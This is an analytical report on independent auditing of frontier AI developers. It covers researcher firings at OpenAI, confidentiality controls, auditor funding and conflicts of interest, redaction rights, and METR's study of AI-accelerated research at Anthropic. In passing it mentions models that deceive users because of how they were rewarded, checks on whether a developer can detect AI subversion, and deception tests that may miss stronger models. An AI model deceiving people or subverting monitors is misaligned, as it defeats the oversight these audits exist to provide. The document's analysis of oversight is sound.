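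OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said a thorough investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They also said OpenAI is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details of the breach, saying the company generally keeps individual employment matters private.

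Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may know of serious misconduct that it can't lawfully or fairly describe in public. But as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company's reply didn't say whether it had told the researchers what the further breach was. That omission is significant because Korbak's complaint is that he never found out which rule he had broken.

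The letter, dated 8 October, urged OpenAI to keep its commitment to embedded auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to support open dialogue between its safety researchers and outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with these recommendations. The letter also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

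The three researchers feared that their dismissals would make former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang wrote that the message to staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". thezvi expects staff to speak less openly whatever the truth about the dismissals. That seems right, because an employee who tells an auditor about a problem gains little personally and could lose a job. If that employee doesn't know what the three did wrong, saying very little is safest.

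The effect is a prediction so far, and an auditor would struggle to measure it because a frightened employee can give much the same interview as one with nothing to report. OpenAI's approved list may help the people on it a little, because they know the company permits the conversation, although they still need to know which subjects are safe. The list probably makes talking to an auditor look more dangerous than before to everyone else.

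### Leaks to rivals and theft of weights

Developers worry that embedded auditors could take what they learn to a competitor. A spy or thief could also use an auditor's access to steal a model's weights, which would give them the model itself. Hurel and colleagues recount how, in 2023, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model without adequate protections, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

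Their taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, proposes controls for each of its categories of risk. The table lists those most relevant to auditors on site.

| Risk | What could happen | Some proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights or trains an imitation on the model's outputs | Secure hardware enclaves, systems that block exports, logged sessions |
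| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Access on a need-to-know basis, separate compartments, intellectual-property clauses |
| Accidental exposure | An auditor or employee leaves sensitive files unprotected | Security training, data-loss prevention tools, a duty to report incidents |
| Stolen credentials | An attacker logs in as an auditor | Hardware security keys, monitoring for unusual activity |
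| Persistent access | An auditor's account still works after the audit | Automatic expiry, departure checklists |

Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access overall, and queries and evaluation results as the least risky. Reading the internals carries a high risk of theft, and seeing training data carries a high risk that someone could reconstruct the model's capabilities. The ratings come from expert workshops and published evidence. The taskforce calls them indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical.

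A device that never leaves the building makes it much harder to copy weights. It does little to prevent capability reconstruction, because an auditor who spends months reading about a training run will remember some of it. Developers therefore also want controls on the auditors themselves. Anthropic has binding agreements with METR's team and withholds the architecture, and developers have discussed barring embedded auditors from working at two companies at the same time.

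Another measure under discussion is to have the developer's employees observe embedded teams as they work. An observer might notice someone photographing a screen, and could explain an unfamiliar tool. But employees will speak less freely in interviews if the company is listening, and the developer will learn which leads the auditors are following before they have finished. Security staff could instead review logs of what auditors opened, report only suspected leaks to the managers under audit, and stay out of interviews. The taskforce has already suggested logs and session reviews.

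The taskforce's ratings cover access to models, data and computing infrastructure. They have no category for internal messages or conversations with staff, the two kinds of access that OpenAI has restricted most. Developers and auditors therefore have less guidance when negotiating these than when negotiating access to weights.

### How METR protects what it learns

Auditors can reduce a developer's worries by protecting its secrets. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. The level appears as a prefix on documents and Slack channels, so staff don't have to remember it. If a model isn't public, only the researchers working on its evaluation can see its outputs. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

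METR checks new employees' backgrounds and references, then trains them individually, with mock questioning about sensitive subjects. Its guidance covers easily overlooked mistakes, such as giving a calendar event a revealing name that a meeting-room screen will display, or betting on a prediction market about something they may know from work. Staff log and review slips and near-misses. They can log in to most services only from approved devices, and automated systems look for signs that someone has taken over an account.

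METR reported in August that someone had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year, though only for public models, and that attackers had later probed its public-facing systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive in either incident. Auditors will become more attractive targets as they gain deeper access to more developers, and a small nonprofit has to defend itself with far fewer people than the companies whose secrets it holds.

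These precautions also limit what METR's staff can tell the public. In its policy, METR asks them to base comments about developers on public information and to avoid sweeping statements outside official communication, such as saying that no developer is close to having a certain ability. Outsiders will therefore learn what the six people at Anthropic find mainly through METR's formal reports.

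## Fees: who pays, what is disclosed and how payment affects findings

Companies usually pay their own financial auditors, under rules that require the fees to be disclosed and limit them. Hardly any such rules exist for AI auditors, who are paid under several different arrangements.

### Five ways to pay an auditor

In the simplest arrangement, the developer pays the auditor. Anthropic, for example, directly funds the work of Faculty, Accenture's AI business. AFP reported that Anthropic did so because of the work's importance and urgency, and that it said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Under this arrangement, the developer pays for checks on its own product, and the auditor can hire people without seeking donations. The drawback is that an auditor may hesitate to publish an unfavourable report for fear of losing business. Suresh Venkatasubramanian,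 a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor might ask "Is my business going to dry up?" before publishing one.

Under a narrower arrangement, the developer covers only the costs of the work, as OpenAI does in Transluce's pilot. This is hard to avoid when a model is unreleased, because only the developer can run it. Free use of a developer's public models is more like income. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies that have given METR access and tokens (the units of text by which developers charge for model use). METR uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so the free tokens save it money on work it would do anyway.

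METR is funded mainly by donations. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. According to RAND (2024), the project committed about $38 million to METR and the research organisation RAND for joint work on evaluations. METR also thanks The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Donors can also have financial interests in AI developers. METR lists as a supporter the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets much of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees doesn't cover developers' shareholders.

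Public money pays for the UK AI Security Institute and also goes to private auditors. The institute is one of METR's funders, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office. A government can cut this funding when it dislikes a finding or when its priorities change.

The remaining model is a levy. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the auditors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They cite spending of $19 billion to $100 billion for the top companies, so each of these would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with input from industry and civil society. It would set eligibility rules, rotate auditors who work with a single company,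 and give auditors a protected channel for reporting interference.

Frontier AI has no such fund yet. The closest is the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which Koivula and Tlaie would like the Forum to expand. They cite a precedent from 1865, when a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery. In response, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, the start of the inspection bodies now known as TÜV. Those entrepreneurs had an interest in strict inspections because a boiler explosion would wreck their own premises. A developer would bear a much smaller share of the harm from a dangerous model.

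A levy also protects auditors only if companies can't avoid it. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and a lender could move to it from another regulator by changing its charter, as Countrywide did in 2007. Washington Mutual, the largest bank it supervised, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue in the years before the bank collapsed in 2008, according to a Senate investigation. Although the agency was a public body, it could still lose fees if banks switched to another regulator. A voluntary AI fund would have the same weakness, since a developer that disliked the fund's auditors could stop contributing.

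### What the auditors and developers have disclosed

OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, credits for its models or both. It said that some decline and that no payment depends on the results, but it gave no amounts. The contract excerpts it published at the same time classed the terms of each agreement as confidential, so a tester may have needed OpenAI's permission to publish its fee. OpenAI has since let Transluce and Apollo Research publish many of the terms of their pilots, including who may talk to whom, and a fee is no more sensitive than that.

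The table gives what is known about the auditors in the current engagements.

| Auditor | Payment from the developer | Other money disclosed | Amounts not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses payment but uses free tokens | Donations and some public money | Value of the tokens |
| Transluce | None for the OpenAI pilot; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Not itemised for the pilot | Value of the computing |
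| Apollo Research | No amount public | None for the pilot | Any fee or credits from OpenAI |
| Goodfire | No amount public | A $50 million funding round | Any fee or credits from OpenAI |
| Faculty | Anthropic pays directly | Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years | The fee for the evaluation itself |

Transluce gives the clearest statement about a particular engagement. It discloses that no money changes hands and what OpenAI provides instead, but not what that is worth. Goodfire's case is more concerning because *Announcing our $50M Series A* names Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, as an investor in Goodfire, which is one of OpenAI's assessors.

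Most of the public figures are for whole organisations, such as METR's $13.6 million in contributions for 2024 and the roughly $71 million in commitments it announced in August 2026. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for AI models, announced a $40 million funding round the same month. Its investors will expect a return, so their support postpones the question of which customers will pay. The Decoder reported that AVERI, the institute that promotes frontier audits, had raised $7.5 million at its launch and was seeking $13 million to pay for 14 staff. One of AVERI's funders is the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in audits becoming common.

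### What a frontier audit might cost

No auditor has published a price for a full frontier audit. Labour costs can be roughly estimated from AVERI's funding target, which is about $930,000 per employee, or $460,000 a year each if the money has to last two years. Rounded to $500,000 per person-year, that rate would put the cost of Apollo's six people working at OpenAI for four months at about $1 million, and METR's six people at Anthropic at about $3 million for a full year. These estimates rely on another organisation's budget and exclude computing costs, so they indicate the order of magnitude at best.

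Even so, labour looks cheap compared with the sums in the levy plan. A contribution of $10 million from one developer would pay for 20 person-years of auditing, and $50 million would pay for 100, which is more than METR's whole staff could work in a year. Koivula and Tlaie say their range is similar to the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500. At these prices, the shortage of qualified people limits auditing more than the shortage of money does, at least for the next year or two.

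The cost of computing could change the estimate considerably. Querying a finished model costs little, but an auditor who wants to retrain several checkpoints of a very large model may need a substantial amount of the developer's hardware. Developers know what this would cost and could publish the value of what they provide.

The Accenture investment doesn't show the price of an audit either. Together, the two companies' commitments average at least $400 million a year, about 400 times the labour estimate for Apollo's pilot. Most of that money presumably goes into building capacity, and without a breakdown outsiders can't tell how much pays for examining Claude.

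### How financial auditors disclose their fees

A company listed in the United States must publish what it paid its auditor in each of the last two years, in four categories: audit fees, audit-related fees, tax fees and all other fees. When fee disclosures began in 2001, Enron reported paying Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services in 2000. Anyone could then see that Andersen had more to lose than an audit contract. Few people acted on this information before Enron collapsed, which is a reason not to expect too much from disclosure alone.

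Other rules limit how much an auditor may depend on one client for fees. The international ethics code for accountants has a rule for clients of public interest, such as listed companies and banks. If one such client provides more than 15 percent of a firm's total fees for two years running, the firm has to tell the client's board, consider having an outside accountant review the audit before the firm issues its opinion, and make sure the dependence is disclosed publicly. If this continues for five years, the firm generally has to resign.

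EU law applies the same 15 percent threshold over three years. If a client's fees exceed it, the auditor must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. If the fees stay above 15 percent, the committee decides whether the auditor may continue, for at most two more years. The EU also caps an auditor's fees for other services to an audit client at 70 percent of the average audit fee over the previous three years. Both sets of rules forbid fees that depend on the audit's outcome, a condition that OpenAI's policy already meets.

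Suppose an AI auditor has an annual cash income of $13 million. Donors give $10 million, developer A pays a fee of $2 million, and developer B pays $1 million. Developer A also provides computing that would cost $3 million at list prices. The auditor's dependence on developer A is then:

| Measure | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fees | 2 ÷ 3 | 67% |
| Share of cash income | 2 ÷ 13 | 15.4% |
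| Share of all resources, including computing | (2 + 3) ÷ (13 + 3) | 31% |

The accountants' rules count only fees, because accounting firms aren't funded by donations. Applied literally, they would make this auditor look heavily dependent on developer A, although A's fee is only 15 percent of its cash income. Counting all cash income seems fairer to a nonprofit. On that measure, the auditor could get below the threshold by cutting A's fee to about $1.94 million, which would hardly change anyone's incentives. If the free computing that A provides is also counted, the auditor is at twice the threshold. A disclosure that left out the computing would therefore miss most of what A contributes.

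The 15 percent threshold is also hard to meet in a market with few clients. Six companies signed the White House Accord in September. If an auditor worked for all six, charged them equal fees and had no other income, each would supply 16.7 percent of its revenue. No specialist auditor funded only by those six could meet the standard. To do so, it would also need donors, public money or customers outside frontier AI.

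Big firms too easily pass a test based on one client's share of total revenue. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion, so the $52 million from Enron was less than 0.6 percent of it, but the Houston office and the partners who handled the account depended on Enron. Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion. Even if all of Anthropic's planned investment were paid to Accenture as fees, it would be about 0.3 percent of that revenue a year. A reader would learn more from knowing what share of Faculty's income comes from Anthropic and whether the people who sign the findings have bonuses that depend on the account.

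The accountants' categories also miss income like that from Accenture's practice for deploying Claude, which earns money from businesses that want help with the model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches broad AI collaboration with Accenture* (2025) described the practice as part of a broad adoption of Anthropic's models. The payments come from Accenture's customers, so they wouldn't appear in any list of what Anthropic paid its auditor. A useful disclosure for AI auditors would include income that depends on the developer's products, whoever pays it.

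### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the regulator over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

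They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under the new rules. The rest kept the old arrangement. The new rules changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors instead of the plants.
- The fee was fixed in advance, at a level meant to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
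- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors chosen by the plants reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. The repeat measurements found that 59 percent did. The auditors' reported readings bunched just below the legal limit, where honest measurements would have been spread out on both sides of it. Some auditors seem to have written down a passing number without doing much measuring.

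Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some of them worked for plants in both groups during the same period, with the same equipment, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules had changed their incentives. This makes it unlikely that the experiment simply attracted more honest auditors.

The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, and most of the cut came from the worst polluters. This makes sense because Gujarat's regulator tended to keep its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme violations, so a plant far above the limit had good reason to clean up once it expected auditors to report honestly. In 2015 the regulator changed its rules to assign auditors at random.

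Because the researchers made all the changes together, their results can't show how much each one contributed. Central payment may have mattered a great deal, or the effect may have come mainly from plants no longer choosing their auditor and from someone repeating the measurements. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that central payment is enough on its own.

The same four economists later tested more frequent inspections in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They helped the regulator roughly double its own inspections at randomly chosen plants, but average emissions barely changed, a smaller effect than honest reports had produced. Inspectors had already been using their judgement to visit the plants they suspected most, and the additional visits went mostly to plants that were not extreme polluters.

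### Credit ratings

Credit ratings are a closer parallel to expert judgement, since a rating is an opinion about a risk that may not materialise for years. The big rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Between those years, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds under different payment models.

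Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* that while only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's on the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated among bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had more to gain. The higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong, and issuers might have shared more information with an agency they were paying. But better information should have lowered some ratings too, and it doesn't easily explain why ratings rose more where expected fees were higher.

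*Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) found that agencies rating the kind of debt behind the 2008 crisis gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. All the issuers paid, but an agency stood to lose more from losing some of them than others.

Some studies find no bias. Covitz and Harrison (2003) tested whether rating agencies were slower to downgrade issuers that mattered more to them commercially, in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation*. They found no such favouritism and concluded that the agencies' concern for their reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. This result is compatible with findings of bias elsewhere if concern for reputation restrains a rater most when investors can soon see its mistakes. An ordinary company's bond has a market price and regular financial news, so a late downgrade embarrasses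 the agency within months. Investors in complex structured debt had much less to check a rating against.

The risk of catastrophe from a frontier model is more like the risk in structured debt, in that an auditor who underestimates it may appear to be right for years.

*Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) describes a partial remedy for rating agencies' conflicts of interest. S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, began rating the same company. Competition from a rater paid by someone else can apparently make a conflicted rater more careful. A government institute that tested some of the same AI models could have that effect on auditors paid by developers, provided both published enough for readers to compare their results.

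### Consulting fees and financial audits

Koivula and Tlaie write that research on financial auditing shows such incentives systematically bias findings towards what managers want. Studies of consulting fees have reached more mixed conclusions.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, compared the auditor fees that American companies had begun to publish with signs that managers had manipulated the accounts. They found that companies paying their auditor more for nonaudit services made larger discretionary accounting adjustments and more often just met or beat analysts' earnings forecasts, as one would expect if auditors went easy on consulting clients.

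*Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* (Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew, 2003) challenged an earlier study that linked non-audit fees to biased earnings reports. It showed that the earlier results depended on how one measured fees and accounting adjustments. Most of the evidence of bias disappeared after accounting for the companies' financial performance.

Other researchers studied decisions that are harder to dispute. An auditor who doubts that a client can survive another year must say so in a going-concern opinion, which most managers dread. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that financially distressed companies were no less likely to receive one if they paid their auditor a lot for consulting. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied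 companies that later had to correct their accounts. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business. Fees for designing financial information systems, a service Congress had just banned auditors from selling to audit clients, were not significantly associated with corrections.

These null results give some support to Anthropic's argument that Accenture's commercial experience could make it a better evaluator. But in all these studies the companies chose how much consulting to buy, and a company with messy accounts might buy more of every service. Factors other than the fee may therefore produce or hide a difference between companies. The Gujarat experiment doesn't have this problem, because a lottery decided which rules applied.

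The auditors in these studies also had strong reasons not to favour their clients. They risked investor lawsuits and the loss of their licences, and they worked to detailed standards that a later investigator could hold them to. Consulting fees may have done little harm because these pressures were strong. Faculty has no comparable standards, so the null results are weaker evidence of what it would do.

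### Access as a form of payment

By refusing fees, METR removes one of the incentives that the Gujarat experiment changed. The developer still decides whether to use METR, what METR can see and whether it comes back. The law required factories in Gujarat to have an audit, and a factory that turned its auditor away would have been in trouble with the regulator. A frontier developer faces only criticism if it ends an auditor's access when their agreement runs out.

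For a research nonprofit, access can be worth more than a fee. Unreleased models and internal records let its staff do work that almost nobody else can do, which attracts good researchers and donors and gives the organisation influence. An auditor that lost its access could keep its grants for a while, but it would have less work to show its donors. METR admitted that worry about deterring developers shaped its judgement calls, which fits this explanation because no fee was at stake.

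METR's published list of evaluation reports allows a crude estimate of its dependence on one developer. Of the 15 reports, 12 were partnerships with developers, and nine of those covered an OpenAI model, so OpenAI had a part in 60 percent of the list. The count leaves out METR's other research, which is extensive. Still, an accounting firm that got 60 percent of its fees from one publicly listed client would be at four times the 15 percent threshold.

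The three reports produced without a developer's involvement all concerned Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. Anyone can download their weights, so METR didn't need permission to test the models and had nothing to lose by being harsh. Testing this way is limited, though, because the weights come without the training records or any account of how the company uses the model.

Access can also serve as a reward, and the prospect of more can affect how sharply an auditor words its findings, even if no one mentions it. Reuters reported that SecureBio may get more access from Anthropic after its current review. Transluce is in a similar position at OpenAI. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment for early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce may have to write its first report while OpenAI is deciding how much to show it next.

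An auditor in this position can still complain, as Apollo Research did in early December. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI wasn't giving Apollo the access it had promised and had treated one part of a model's training as the whole scope of the evaluation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts, its monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He added that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

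Neither man identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't judge who is right about the access. The exchange does show that dependence doesn't always keep an auditor quiet, since Apollo was complaining about the people who would decide its next request. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks Apollo currently has too little access for its task and will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

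Some of the Gujarat reforms could also apply to auditors' access. The fixed fee worked partly because a plant couldn't raise or lower it after seeing the auditor's attitude. A developer could likewise commit to the duration and scope of an auditor's access before work starts, and settle the terms of any follow-on work before it sees the first report. Transluce's 2027 assessment would be a good opportunity to try this. OpenAI could promise minimum terms now and still negotiate additions later.

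Random assignment is harder with so few auditors, some of whom specialise. But two or three could probably do a general review of a company's monitoring, and a public body or an independent fund could draw lots among those without serious conflicts of interest. The developer would have to accept the result, because being able to reject it and ask for another draw would let the developer choose its auditor again.

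Repeat checks would also work in part for AI audits. A smokestack's emissions have one true value at a given moment, which a second team can measure with the same instrument, but nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a disaster that way. A second team could still rerun an evaluation on the same checkpoint, or draw a new sample from the same logs and see whether it finds the incidents that the first team reported. The developer would have to preserve the checkpoint and logs and give more people access, which adds to its security risk.

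It seems impossible to reward auditors directly for being right about rare catastrophes, since nobody can wait for one to happen. A fund could instead adapt the auditing games that researchers already play, by mixing models with planted flaws into an auditor's work and paying more to auditors who find the flaws without wrongly flagging harmless models. This would reward skill at finding the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant. It would also give auditors a reason to report bad news that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

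Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because auditors reported honestly to a regulator that could close them. A pooled fund could take over paying AI auditors fairly quickly, and at the prices estimated here the cost would be negligible for developers. But the fund couldn't make developers give auditors access or make anyone act on the findings.

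## Reporting to the developer and to the public

Before the public reads an auditor's findings, the developer receives a draft, corrects mistakes and marks what must be removed. How much the public learns depends on who has the final say at each stage, which varies among the 2026 agreements.

### From private draft to publication

An audit report starts as a private draft, and the auditor alone decides what goes into it. The developer then checks the draft for factual errors, such as a misread log or a missed safeguard, and the auditor may ask for more evidence in reply. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report, exchanges like these led to several revisions of both the report and the review.

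This probably improved both documents, but when an auditor finds a weak argument and the developer repairs it before publication, outsiders don't learn that the company's own staff had been satisfied with the weak version. METR left more of the process visible in May 2026, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and development (R&D) and wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One objection was that a staff survey had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Readers can compare that review with METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

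The auditor makes the final decision about its findings during the fact check, at least formally. But a developer without the right to edit a report can still persuade the auditor to change it. METR and Redwood, for example, changed the tone and emphasis of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it.

The developer usually makes the final decision on redactions. The auditor can object, and some agreements provide an appeal inside the company. If the objection fails, the auditor can generally tell the public that it disagrees or that the missing material mattered, but not what the material was. METR uses a short redaction summary for this, so readers know roughly how much to discount the rest of the report. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

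In most of the newer agreements, the auditor decides whether to publish, whereas testers needed written approval under the contracts OpenAI excerpted in 2025. The complete report stays with the developer and sometimes also goes to its board, as the White House Accord envisages. The details therefore reach people who could act on them, but no one outside the company.

### The October negotiations

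The developers did not offer these publication rights at first. In the second week of October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the issue was hard to settle because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how risky its model is.

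For example, an auditor may conclude that a model is more likely to deceive its users because of how the developer rewarded it in training. The reward method that explains this behavior is a trade secret. If the auditor leaves it out, readers learn about the problem but can't tell whether it is likely to recur in the next model.

On 14 October, METR proposed its own terms, asking developers to allow timely publication and transparency about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its programme the next day and said that it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. Another person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. According to Clubic's summary of its public explanation, Anthropic wants to be accountable without disclosing everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some,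 such as details of training and computing power, is a commercial secret.

OpenAI responded publicly in November, when it announced its pilots. In the passage thezvi quotes, the company said the assessors had helped shape its protocols, which were meant to give them deep access and preserve their independence while protecting its secrets. Both companies eventually conceded that auditors could publish unfavourable conclusions, but kept control over the evidence.

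### What each auditor may publish

| Agreement | Who decides on publication | What the developer can take out | What the auditor can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic | Anything, since it can withhold approval | Not public |
| Anthropic's second tier | The auditor | Redactions allowed | Can challenge them publicly |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | METR | Material in narrow categories fixed in advance | Can challenge redactions without revealing their content |
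| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

The biggest difference at Anthropic is between the first tier, where auditors need Anthropic's approval to publish, and the second. If SecureBio publishes a favourable first-tier review of Anthropic's chapter on biological weapons, readers can't be sure that an unfavourable one would have appeared. Such a review is therefore more useful to Anthropic than to the public, unless Anthropic commits beforehand to approving whatever SecureBio concludes.

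Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is sensible but would be hard to enforce, because almost every unfavourable finding will rest on confidential information, and OpenAI would nearly always have an acceptable reason to request a removal. The rule does protect the conclusions themselves, because OpenAI could hardly claim that they are trade secrets.

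Both of OpenAI's agreements use the word "request", which suggests that the auditor could refuse. In Transluce's case, a dispute about redactions goes to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. All of these people belong to OpenAI or the foundation above it, so if OpenAI insists, a request probably works much like a requirement.

### Statements by employees

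Under OpenAI's most unusual condition, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in September. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, and could also look for a gap in the monitoring records. If it found one, it could publish the finding without an attestation, subject to redactions. But if OpenAI declined to confirm the statement and Apollo couldn't get the records, Apollo could report only the refusal and its effect on the conclusions.

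Auditors have good reason to want written confirmation of what engineers tell them, because engineers misremember things and an informal remark isn't a company's considered account of its systems. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm important matters in writing. Their standards treat these letters as a supplement to other evidence, but an auditor who can't get the required confirmations generally has to decline to give an opinion on the accounts, which gives the company a strong reason to provide them. But if OpenAI refuses, Apollo still publishes a report, and many readers will skip the paragraph about the limitation.

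Asking for an attestation may also expose the source. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, so a question about the September monitor would narrow the source to a few people. After the autumn dismissals, an engineer might well not want to be one of them. Apollo can reduce this risk by searching the records first and asking for an attestation only if the search fails. OpenAI has some reason to attest to true statements, because a report that listed ten refusals would look bad even if nobody knew what they concerned.

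### Results about internal models

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results about such models, so its public report will include only results from released models. OpenAI has a clear interest in this restriction because a test result could reveal that a model exists and how capable it is.

The restriction matters a good deal for this assignment because Transluce is examining whether OpenAI's alignment tests work, and a test that detects deception in a released model may miss it in a stronger one. If Transluce found such a failure, it could presumably tell the public that the restriction had affected its conclusions, but not that the test had failed.

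Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is much better than giving them only to the managers whose tests Transluce is assessing, since the committee can question those managers and can't later claim it wasn't told. But Transluce's published terms don't commit the committee to answering the report or making any of it public. Outsiders will know that the committee received the full findings but will have to infer from OpenAI's later behaviour whether it acted on them.

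Anthropic has allowed METR to publish results that depend on unreleased models, and these results show how much a publication ban can leave out. In the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had estimated that its progress was about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's estimate was 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that its rate had otherwise not changed. He thinks the internal models made that argument untenable.

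### METR's study of AI research at Anthropic

METR got those figures from a study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The concern behind the study is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps build better AI, which then does even more of the work on its successor. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November.

The study was separate from Anthropic's embedded programme. Anthropic and METR had started the process earlier in the year, and Anthropic's redaction rights were broader than those it later agreed to for the embedded team. METR explains the rules in a summary, translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and disclose whether Anthropic had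 redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

The access was exceptional. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, METR saw:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and what the agents spent on them
- historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models
- figures for computing power, headcount and the amount of code that staff produce
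- internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff and met often with the two researchers it believed knew the most at Anthropic about measuring this acceleration.

There were limits even before the redactions. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews kept to a predefined scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Three of the most important models appear in the report as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, with training runs that finished between July and October. METR understood that Anthropic used different codenames internally, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

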